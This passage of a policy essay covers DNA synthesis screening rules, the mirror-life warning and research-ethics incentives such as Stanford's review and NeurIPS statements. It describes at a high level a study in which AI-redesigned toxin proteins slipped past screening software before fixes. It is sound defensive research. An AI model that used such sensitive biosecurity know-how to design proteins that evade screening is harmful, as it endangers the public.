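| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private companies as well as public bodies | Stalled over its rules on genetic modification |

CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions dated 30 November, explains that the purchasing deadlines have not yet arrived. Parts of the 2023 guidance stay in place until the new policy is fully implemented. Most screening in the United States and Britain is still done under the voluntary system that the companies built.

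The EU proposal goes furthest. It would cover private buyers and allow fines of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue for companies that break the rules. The British guidance recommends checks similar to the American ones but has no comparable means of enforcement.

Mehta and Hopkins expect American rules to spread through trade. Buyers in the United States account for about 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign companies that want their business would have to comply. Mehta and Hopkins think requirements covering the whole US market could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. China has no national guidance, but its large supplier BGI has joined the IGSC. The argument is weaker for companies that sell only in their own countries, and a buyer could evade screening through just one of them.

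### How researchers shaped the standards

Scientists have also worked on the technical details of screening, where a small choice can determine how many orders a company has to review. The 2023 guidance and the first draft of the 2024 framework covered any sequence found only in a regulated organism. Researchers and others objected, and the final framework narrowed this to genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The change should reduce false alarms, but applying the narrower definition depends on knowing what each gene does.

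NIST also led the American group that worked on a 2024 international standard for companies that make double-stranded DNA. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* calls it the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening, though no country has to adopt it.

Companies need a list of dangerous sequences to screen orders against, but publishing the list could help someone who wants to cause harm. In 2019 researchers at MIT launched SecureDNA, a free system that encrypts both the order and the database before comparing them. The customer's design stays private, and users can't read the list. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) provides free, open-source screening software. Free tools weaken the argument that screening costs too much, although a person still has to handle any order the software flags.

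### The 2025 study of AI-designed proteins

Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known ones, but AI tools can design proteins that differ from anything in nature. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleagues tested whether screening would miss such proteins while preparing for a workshop in October 2023. According to The Tech (2025), they used AI to redesign a known toxin and submitted the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies. Nearly all the sequences passed the screening.

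At the workshop they met Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, who told Horvitz that he probably shouldn't distribute the paper. So the team had to warn the companies without making the weakness public.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of DNA screening software. The team included people from DNA companies, makers of screening software and IBBIS. They generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on a computer, and thousands got past the software. The team repaired the software before publishing, and the updated tools caught about 97% of the variants the team considered most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec.

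Nobody knows how many of these proteins would work, because the team designed them only on a computer. Both the missed 3% and the detected 97% may therefore include many harmless molecules. The people who built some of the tools also helped test them. That gave the team the access it needed to fix the problem, but an independent test would be stronger evidence. In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), Horvitz found that two of four updated tools already exceeded the standard in the 2024 US framework, but still called for new approaches to screening.

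The journal Science published the study two years after the workshop, without its most sensitive data and code. IBBIS controls access to that material and sorts it into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want it must explain who they are and what they plan to do, and biosecurity experts review each request. Approved users sign an agreement that limits what they may share.

Szilard's secrecy campaign failed because he needed the cooperation of rival laboratories, but Wittmann and colleagues held all of their own data and could restrict access without rivals' help. Managed access protects only this dataset, though, and other researchers with similar AI tools could produce their own. It also makes the results harder to check, since anyone repeating the full analysis first needs permission.

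## Mirror life: researchers who warned before the technology existed

Horvitz and his colleagues could measure the weakness they found because DNA companies were already using the software. Nobody can run such a test on mirror life, a hypothetical form of life made entirely from mirror images of life's molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had once hoped to create mirror life, warned that it could do catastrophic harm and asked that nobody make it.

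### Why a mirror bacterium might spread

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that evolution could not reverse all these molecules at once because it works in small steps. But a laboratory might one day build a mirror bacterium.

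On its own, a mirror bacterium would grow like the ordinary one it was modelled on. But other organisms' defences might not work against it, because they depend heavily on molecules that fit together, as a glove fits one hand. To make antibodies, an animal's immune system usually has to recognise the invader, cut up its proteins and display the pieces. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted the cutting and have not reliably triggered antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly leak into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria might get in the same way and multiply unchecked. They would not need to be adapted to a particular host, so they might infect a very wide range of animals and plants.

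Outside the body, mirror bacteria would be immune to phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not eat them. Many nutrients are chiral and would have the wrong form for mirror bacteria, but Adamala and colleagues argue that many environments contain enough nutrients with no handedness for common bacteria to grow.

Some of these claims are firmer than others. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who co-chaired the group, was completely certain of the claim about phages when he spoke to Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025). The argument about immunity depends more on inference from experiments with single molecules. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and say only that they cannot rule out the worst case, in which mirror bacteria cause widespread deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and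 animal species, including humans.

Adamala and colleagues considered making mirror bacteria dependent on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, a safeguard similar to the weakened bacteria of Asilomar. They rejected it because the bacteria might evolve a way round it, and because anyone who had the bacteria could remove the safeguard fairly easily. They also doubted that anyone could spread antibiotics or mirror phages widely enough to stop an outbreak in the wild. They therefore opposed making mirror bacteria at all.

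### How the warning began

The idea that mirror life could be dangerous is more than thirty years old. In 1992, after a team made the first mirror-image protein, chemists at Purdue University pointed out that a mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that synthetic biologists did not take this seriously at the time because such an organism seemed so remote.

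In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalled that everybody "thought this was cool" and that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was in the room. The foundation later funded a project to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, puts the grant at $4 million, while Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* gives $3 million. Public funders in China and Europe also paid for mirror biology.

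Others were already looking into the danger. Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder now called Coefficient Giving, had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone on its biosecurity staff suggested adding mirror life. In 2019 it began to fund Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity work at MIT. Esvelt read about microbial growth, predators and immunity, and grew worried. In February 2022 he described the problem over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, and neither did the leading ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he then consulted.

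Relman and Szostak then worked with a group that included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who shared the 2019 grant. From late 2023 they asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would pose an existential threat. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he looked at the earlier steps of the immune response, since the cells that first detect an invader also use chiral receptors. Relman and James Wagstaff of Open Philanthropy persuaded Glass in early 2024, when they visited him and went through the arguments. "The more this went on, the more I started feeling ill," Glass told Ornes.

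Adamala and colleagues write that most of them were sceptical at first. That makes the warning more persuasive, although a specialist who heard the argument and stayed sceptical would have had little reason to sign.

### What the 38 authors asked for

"Confronting risks of mirror life" came out in *Science* on 12 December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. It recommended prohibiting research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders say publicly that they won't support it. It also recommended preventing the production of some components, such as a complete mirror genome, and considering monitoring who buys the building blocks of mirror DNA.

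The researchers asked for no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for research or medicine, and wanted most work on non-mirror synthetic cells to continue. In the essay *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, published in The Scientist, Adamala and Glass describe themselves as "passionate defenders" of scientific freedom who rarely call for a ban.

By 2025 they seemed to have persuaded the few people who wanted to build mirror cells. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* that, as far as they knew, all research with that goal had stopped. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be pursuing it.

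### Meetings and reviews

Before publication, members of the group briefed the White House, the UK and Singapore governments and the United Nations. Afterwards, eleven of them became advisers to a new non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which pays for meetings and research on the risk. Its funders include Coefficient Giving and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. The fund's director, James Smith, told 80,000 Hours that probably only ten people in the world work on the problem full time.

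At the Asilomar anniversary in February 2025, nearly 100 people signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. About as many scientists and ethicists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June, and many of them thought self-regulation was not enough, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. A meeting in Manchester followed in September. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes another meeting, hosted by Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno, that drew more than 125 people. The organisers planned a further conference in Singapore for autumn 2026.

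This activity is less independent than it looks. The dialogue fund helped to pay for the Arizona and Nevada meeting. It also requested and sponsored a September 2025 workshop at the US National Academies, which the two writers in Think Global Health described as an independent investigation. But the Academies' record of the workshop, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), lists the conflicting views of individual participants rather than simply endorsing the warning. One said that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat was missing. Another thought it premature to choose measures to reduce the risk, and a third wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would pause and reassess.

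Governments and international bodies mostly treated mirror organisms separately from mirror molecules. Angela McLean, the UK's chief scientific adviser, chaired a discussion in January 2025. The resulting note, the UK Government's *Mirror life*, recommends keeping the two distinct so that regulation doesn't stifle useful work. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits in creating mirror life beyond satisfying "scientific curiosity and technical ambition". In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee had already gone further by recommending a precautionary global moratorium.

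### From advice to funding rules

A UNESCO committee cannot impose a moratorium, and in February 2026 Ireland saw no sign of one. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, was disappointed, because he considered a promise not to work directly on creating mirror life "a simple ask". The Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy had said they would not fund such work. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

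The strongest measure came in July 2026, when the US government included mirror organisms in its ban on federal funding for dangerous research. The National Science Foundation had paid for work towards mirror cells only seven years earlier. Officials may have had several reasons for adding mirror organisms, but they probably wouldn't have done so without the 2024 warning, since so few people had discussed the danger before then.

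Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, see a rare chance to stop a threat from arising, which should be easier than containing it afterwards. The measures so far may have reduced the risk very little in the short term, because nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium. They matter more if the technical report is right that, without a warning, ordinary well-intentioned research would probably have led to one eventually. Most experts expected that to take 10 to 30 years.

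### Researchers who doubt the danger

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Nobody has yet built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, made a similar point in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) and added that nobody knows whether mirror bacteria would be viable outside very controlled conditions. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin put mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wanted more study.

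Adamala replies in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror life no longer depends on breakthroughs that might never happen, and that she could list the remaining steps. She doesn't claim that it is close. Being far off is also a weak argument against acting now if a technology is easiest to steer early, although it does weaken the case for restricting research that is many steps removed from a living cell.

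The disagreement about immunity is more serious. David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the *Science* article exaggerated the danger and the technical report was more reasoned. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), he wanted more discussion of how the immune system might respond, what makes a microbe cause disease, and how many drugs doctors could try. Other critics point out that glycans, which are sugar chains, already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, even in pathogens, and that the immune system can recognise both.

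Relman compares the likely effect of mirror bacteria to inherited immune deficiencies. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* recounts that children who lack certain receptors for detecting microbes have died young even with antibiotics and other treatment. The immune system can detect some glycans, or sugars, despite their handedness, but its response might still be too weak to clear an infection.

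Experiments could settle part of this without anyone making a mirror cell. Computer simulations by Fady's institute suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, and the institute has listed questions about immunity for laboratories to answer. Researchers could test how immune cells react to mirror molecules. Esvelt thinks the main uncertainty is now which bacterium would be worst, rather than whether mirror life is dangerous. That seems too confident when so many of these experiments haven't been done.

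*Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that mirror life adds little to the risk of biological weapons, because a malicious group would find a dangerous mirror pathogen even harder to engineer than a dangerous ordinary one. The two writers in Think Global Health agree that mirror life would be an odd choice of weapon, since it would harm everyone, but they worry about an extremist group that wants to do that.

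The case against building mirror bacteria holds even if the sceptics are right. If a complete mirror organism has almost no practical use, as both WHO and NTI's *Risky Business* conclude, a small chance of catastrophe is reason enough not to build one. The argument is much weaker for mirror molecules, which do have uses.

### Useful molecules and the mirror ribosome

The body's enzymes have trouble breaking down mirror molecules, so a drug made from them could last longer and provoke less of an immune reaction. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, accepts that the risks deserve thought but says in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* that "we should not restrict research too early".

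The hardest case is the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Zhu's laboratory is trying to build a mirror version, which could make mirror proteins for medicine more efficiently than chemists can. Adamala would set the limit on research there, because she thinks the path from a working mirror ribosome to a self-replicating cell would be fairly short. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) wants people to bridge their differences. He told Ornes that it was "crucial" to distinguish mirror-image molecular biology from mirror-image life. He would rather have guidelines for every kind of unnatural molecule that might harm health.

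Some compromise is possible. Fady would prefer that nobody make mirror ribosomes, but could accept their use in a test tube if researchers never put them into a living or synthetic cell. Even Ellington told the National Academies workshop that the mirror ribosome might be a red line. Such a promise would be hard to enforce, though, because a laboratory that kept it for years could still leave the next laboratory with most of what it needed to put mirror ribosomes into a cell.

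### Whether to publish the warning

A warning can also be an information hazard, as one of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees pointed out. George Church, one of the 38, told Harvard Magazine that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work, and Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* repeats the remark. Church may be right, but such a person could also learn from his remark where to look.

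Secrecy has its own dangers, as Crawford, Adamson and Ladish argue about biology in general. In this case it would probably also have failed, because the relevant chemistry was in journals, public agencies were funding more of it, and the 1992 warning was in print. Chemists and synthetic biologists knew little of one another's progress, so each group might have kept supplying what the other lacked. Someone had to tell them, and doing so while a mirror bacterium was still far beyond anyone's ability helped malicious readers less than waiting would have.

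The technical report is harder to judge because it covers how people might create mirror bacteria as well as the harm these could do. The authors could have limited access to parts of it, as Horvitz's team later did with its data. But that would have made it harder for Perrin and other critics to check the argument, and the authors had asked for that scrutiny.

### A partial exception to Collingridge misalignment

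Mirror life at first closely followed the pattern of Collingridge misalignment. The scientists who wanted to make mirror cells missed the danger, and the alarm came from a foundation's biosecurity staff, from Esvelt, known for work on gene drives, and from Relman, who studied microbes and infectious disease. Adamala told Ornes she was embarrassed that she had not raised the risks first. The case looks like a counterexample because people who could have built the technology later helped to stop it.

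The builders' reasons also differed a little from those Nathan and Hyams heard. Glass blames specialisation more than any dislike of policy. He and his colleagues were excited by a hard engineering problem, and nobody at the 2019 workshop had the training to see what was wrong with it. Once specialists explained the danger, Glass and Adamala became two of the most prominent people warning about it, which made the warning much harder to dismiss as an outsider's fear. An immunologist at the 2019 workshop might have changed their minds in a way that an ethics course might not have.

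The warnings did not persuade everyone. Zhu, who knows the chemistry as well as anyone and is still working to finish a mirror ribosome, is not convinced.

### How little there was to lose

Most of the scientists involved lost little by giving up mirror cells. The American grant was a few million dollars, no product depended on mirror cells, and the 2024 recommendations protected research on mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells. Smith expects no strong commercial pressure to make mirror life. Adamala and the biochemist Michael Kay abandoned an ambition but could keep working in their fields.

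Scientists agree least about the mirror ribosome, which a laboratory is working on and which might have a market. This suggests that having little to lose made it much easier for them to agree about mirror bacteria. But a mirror ribosome is also safer and more useful than a mirror bacterium, so people would disagree about it more even if nobody's career were at stake. Research with few uses tends to attract little money, so it is hard to tell whether the scientists were persuaded by a good argument or had no reason to resist it. Esvelt, at least, has acted against his own interest before. After he helped to invent gene drives, which can spread a genetic change through a whole wild population, he argued against using them for profit until safeguards were in place.

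Glass doubts that mirror life will stay unprofitable. He told Noema that he could imagine a drug company promising to build a completely safe version and asking people to trust its containment. The company and its investors would oppose a ban proposed at that point, and patients who wanted the drug might oppose it too.

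## Grants, papers, prizes and university funding as incentives

Researchers often have more at stake than those who gave up work on mirror cells. Training them for meetings with legislators, for example, gives them a skill but no reason to use it. Another approach is to attach conditions to rewards that researchers already seek. Nathan and Hyams proposed adding catastrophic risk to the rules for grants. Stanford University has tried something similar with AI grants, the NeurIPS conference with papers, the iGEM competition with student medals, and the British government with university funding.

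### What responsible-innovation programmes leave out

For years, funders have asked how research affects society. In Europe this is usually called responsible research and innovation. Researchers are supposed to anticipate what their work might lead to, and to involve the people it could affect while there is still time to change course. Sundaram writes that the approach drew attention to ordinary bench scientists. Before that, people had mostly thought about the public-facing parts of biotechnology, such as clinical trials.

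Nathan and Hyams found that these programmes mostly don't cover global catastrophes, though they easily could, since a global catastrophe is an effect on society. One reason may be that researchers who have to list risks tend to list the ones they already manage. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes a British grant call that required nanoscience researchers to submit a register of risks. Very few applicants mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about fairly minor matters such as laboratory safety.

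Grant applicants have little to gain by describing a disaster that their project might cause, because it gives reviewers a reason to fund another project. The US National Science Foundation, UK Research and Innovation and the European Commission's Horizon 2020 programme have all asked applicants about impact, but mainly about public benefit. Many applicants may also not know what to write. Sundaram thinks that scientists outside a few fields may never have heard of existential risk, and she found little work on wider ethical questions in pathogen research beyond the legally required safety assessments.

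### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

American universities already have ethics committees, called institutional review boards, but these protect the people who take part in a study. Under federal rules, the boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Much AI research has no human participants, so it often needs no ethics review.

In 2020 a group at Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe its first year, when it reviewed proposals to the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The process has five steps:

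1. Applicants add a statement of about a page to their proposal. They describe the main risks to society, give a general principle for reducing each one, and explain how their own design follows it.
2. HAI judges the proposals on scientific merit and passes on those it wants to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel's members come from fields such as philosophy, medicine, sociology and computer science.
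4. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and asks some applicants to respond, more than once if necessary.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and HAI releases the money.

The Stanford Ethics and Society Review's instructions for applicants, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, leave the decision to HAI's leaders if the panel and the applicants cannot agree. The reviewers began requiring a concrete plan after early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

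The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, asked 16 of the teams to respond, and eventually supported all 41. But on 26 of the 35 smaller projects, panellists raised a problem that the researchers had not mentioned.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the leaders of those 35 projects, and about two thirds replied. All who replied were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their research. Stanford Ethics and Society Review gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for that figure, which is wide because so few leaders replied. If the review influenced none of those who didn't reply, the share of all leaders surveyed would be about 38%.

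"Influenced" can describe a very minor effect, so the interviews are more informative. Of 16 researchers, four could name something specific they had changed. One engineering team was considering making privacy its main research question. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five said the review had changed nothing, and one said the panel's comments might have helped but came after the team had collected its data. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group, and a few researchers said they had applied partly because of the review.

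Two of the projects show the difference between real and token changes. One team was developing AI tutors, and the panel worried that schools would use them to replace teachers. The team promised to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, which limits what it can build. Another team was developing sensors that detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. The panel asked for specific design features, but the researchers mostly explained how they would protect their data. The panel settled for a promise to describe the sensor's privacy features in every paper, which would not stop a company from copying the sensor without those features.

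Some researchers found the process bureaucratic. One, whose team had exchanged several rounds of comments with the panel, said the last round felt "a little bit like busy work". But the requirement does seem to matter, since 37% of those the panel had not asked to respond would take part again only if they had to. Reputation matters too. One engineer's team spent two hours thinking of harmful uses for their technology because they did not want to embarrass themselves in front of the panel. In the survey, 73% agreed that the review made public criticism of their project less likely.

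The evaluation covers what researchers said and promised, but not whether they kept their promises. Bernstein and colleagues were arranging for researchers to report whether they had done so in their annual updates to the funder.

### Whether the Stanford review covers catastrophe

By November 2024 the Ethics and Society Review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers (Stanford HAI, 2024). The most common risks were bias (80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). Catastrophe is not among the common categories, and the instructions to applicants don't mention it. They suggest four kinds of risk to consider, including dual use, but the example of dual use is an employer or an authoritarian government using sensors for surveillance.

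One team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While working through the examples in the instructions, the researchers realised that someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel thought this was not enough for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily went back to the panel. The panel then began to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

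A new poison is unlikely to cause a global catastrophe, but the case suggests that a grant condition can draw researchers' attention to a serious hazard. Funders could easily add examples about engineered viruses or uncontrollable AI. If an example about surveillance led chemists to think about poisons, the new examples might lead other applicants to think about those risks.

The review still applies. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals that closed in August, requires the one-page statement and lists the review's recommendation among the selection criteria. The panel has some power because teams compete for the money. In the previous round, 272 teams applied and 29 won grants (Stanford HAI, 2026).

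That power doesn't extend far beyond the grant. The 2026 call offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000, less than $2 million in total, and the companies that build frontier AI models don't need it. Bernstein and colleagues respond to concerns about academic freedom by noting that researchers can still pay for a project with other money. That is a fair answer, but it also means the review cannot stop a dangerous project.

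Most of the researchers surveyed thought the panel should have the power to reject an especially problematic proposal, but some engineers were more hesitant in interviews. One argued that ethical concerns about where research might lead make it more important to do the research. Supporters of the H5N1 experiments made a similar argument. At least one panellist had wanted to veto several projects.

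A national funder would have much more influence. The Stanford group has urged the National Science Foundation to ask every applicant about possible harm to society, and to add reviewers who can judge the answers. Adding reviewers may matter more, because the scientists who proposed mirror bacteria to the foundation needed advice from an immunologist more than they needed a question about harm.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

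A conference can reach far more researchers than one university's grant programme, but it reaches them when most of the work is finished. Researchers compete to publish at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In 2020 its organisers required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit. The organisers told authors that they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, so authors had little reason to write a good one.

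*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collects the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. In about 10% of papers, authors effectively opted out, which the organisers allowed for very theoretical work. The share was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The statements also leaned positive, with words meaning "positive" appearing 4.6 times per statement on average and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times, though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. They also cite a small survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and nearly half had spent less than one.

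A few authors wrote much more. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable". Both were written under the same requirement, so it probably did more to give space to researchers who already cared about these questions than to get others to care.

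*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) sorted the contents of 300 of the statements into themes. The most common was efficiency, in 30% of statements, which authors often treated as a benefit without saying who would gain. Bias came up in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10%, and jobs in 6%. Catastrophe was not a theme. The analysis looked for recurring topics, so a few authors may have mentioned catastrophe, but it was not a common concern among AI researchers in 2020.

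Some authors used wording supplied by the organisers to state that their work had no foreseeable consequences for society. Others described a possible harm but argued that their own contribution was too small to make it worse. Each may have been right about their own paper, but many small improvements across a field can create a serious risk, and statements about single papers are a poor way to notice it.

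Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors probably wrote their statements near the end of a project. This was partly because the organisers announced the rule when much of the research was well advanced. By that stage, authors can change how they describe their work but are unlikely to change the research.

### The checklist that replaced them

NeurIPS dropped its separate broader impact statement in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. Authors now complete a checklist on good research practice, which includes a question about effects on society. The current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) requires the checklist but not a section on broader impact. Any discussion of harm has to fit within the page limit, so it takes space from technical results.

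Authors can also answer no. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, states that its authors briefly discussed one benefit and "did not address any negative societal impacts". That answer is honest and reasonable for a paper on statistical testing, but it also shows how little the question requires. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of a neighbouring field, argues that a long checklist makes researchers think of ethics as bureaucracy, and that their readers never see the answers.

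NeurIPS also has a code of ethics, which is stricter. The organisers can reject a paper that violates it, or revoke a publication later. They do not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and they expect authors to add safeguards before releasing models with a high risk of misuse. Authors should also consider whether people could use their technology to "harm, injure or kill". That wording would cover a catastrophe, but the code does not mention catastrophes or AI systems that escape human control.

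### What authors change after an ethics complaint

The best evidence on whether such reviews change research comes from another conference, ICLR, which publishes its reviews and the papers it rejects. ICLR's reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 flagged submissions. They then looked for later versions of the rejected and withdrawn ones, and compared 446 pairs of original and later versions by hand.

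| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In the last group, authors made changes such as removing information that identified people, adding safety tests and restricting access to data. In the other groups, authors had at most rewritten the paper. Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Reviewers at the next conference would not know about the earlier complaint, and usually only one of the three to five original reviewers had raised it.

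These figures may make ethics review look weaker than it is. They leave out accepted papers, whose authors may have kept their promises, and projects that researchers abandoned because of a complaint. Some of the complaints may also have been wrong. But some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. Only three of the 25 researchers whom Nishi and colleagues invited agreed to an interview, so the researchers' motives remain unclear. One interviewee described peer review as an "editorial process" that determines which stories people see.

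Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier complaints when they resubmit a paper. They also suggest an ethics review before researchers collect their data, which is close to what Stanford does. The Stanford interviews support the idea, since one researcher could not act on the panel's advice because the data already existed.

### Medals for students at iGEM

The International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition reaches scientists before they have careers to protect. It grew out of a 2003 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and now attracts several hundred teams a year from around the world, many of them made up of undergraduates. Each team designs a biological system, usually by adding new genes to a microbe, and presents it at a final event.

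Teams in the iGEM competition win bronze, silver and gold medals by meeting published criteria, so they don't compete with each other for them. The criteria include what iGEM calls human practices: working out how a project might affect the world and responding to what people outside the laboratory say about it. To take part, teams must describe their hazards to the organisers and get permission before using organisms or genetic parts outside an approved list. They may not release modified organisms from the laboratory, and the organisers can disqualify a team that breaks the rules.

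The medal criteria are easier to satisfy superficially than the safety rules. A team can interview a few experts and quote them on its website without changing its plans, but to use an unapproved organism it has to convince someone who can refuse permission.

iGEM also comes closer to covering catastrophic risk than Stanford or NeurIPS, though it does so through safety rules. It keeps students away from the most dangerous pathogens and restricts work on gene drives. These rules limit what students do during the competition. Whether they make students more careful later is harder to tell. Some former participants now work in biosecurity, but students who already cared about safety may have been more likely to enter, or to take the safety work seriously. A convincing test would compare participants with similar students who applied to join a team and did not get a place.

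### The UK Research Excellence Framework

The Research Excellence Framework, or REF, is the British government's periodic assessment of university research. The results guide how funding bodies share out about £2 billion a year. Since 2014 universities have had to submit case studies of how their research has affected the world outside academia. Expert panels score these on reach and significance. Impact made up 20% of the overall result in 2014 and 25% in 2021, and the funding bodies plan to keep it at 25% for the next assessment, in 2029.

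Rios Rojas and colleagues quote the 2014 definition of impact, which covers any "effect on, change or benefit to" the economy, society, culture, public policy, health, the environment or quality of life. Policy is therefore only one of several kinds of impact that count. The share of case studies about policy depends on how they are classified, because a single case study can include claimed effects on a law, a health service and an industry.

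The REF has a clear advantage over the other schemes because a university has to show results, not just good intentions. The money goes to the university, which gives it a reason to allow researchers time for policy work. In surveys, scientists named lack of time and lack of recognition as two of the main barriers. But researchers may receive none of the money themselves.

The REF doesn't require anyone to consider catastrophic risk, but researchers who work on it can get credit. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk submitted a case study to the 2021 assessment, claiming that it had created a parliamentary group on future generations, inspired a campaign for a bill on the same subject, and changed international norms on publishing AI research. It also claimed that governments and AI companies had introduced measures to reduce existential risk. These are changes in policy and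 practice, which most of the Stanford and NeurIPS evidence doesn't show, but they are not evidence that the risk fell. The REF probably did little to cause them, because the centre exists to reduce such risks and would have wanted to influence policy anyway.

### Visible results and prevention

Rewarding impact can steer researchers towards results that they can document. Rios Rojas and colleagues list indicators of impact that include citations in government reports, changes in public understanding and work with campaign groups. A researcher can cite a parliamentary group they helped to launch, but has almost nothing to submit after quietly persuading a colleague not to run a dangerous experiment. Describing the experiment in a public case study might also be an information hazard.

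Timing makes this worse, because the 2021 assessment counted only impact that occurred between August 2013 and December 2020. Mirror bacteria are so far off that nobody could show within such a period that a warning had prevented them, though the researchers could claim credit for a new funding rule or a government report. A university that wanted a high score would therefore do better to back work on recognised problems, where a study can change a policy within a few years, than early work on a technology that is still easy to redirect.

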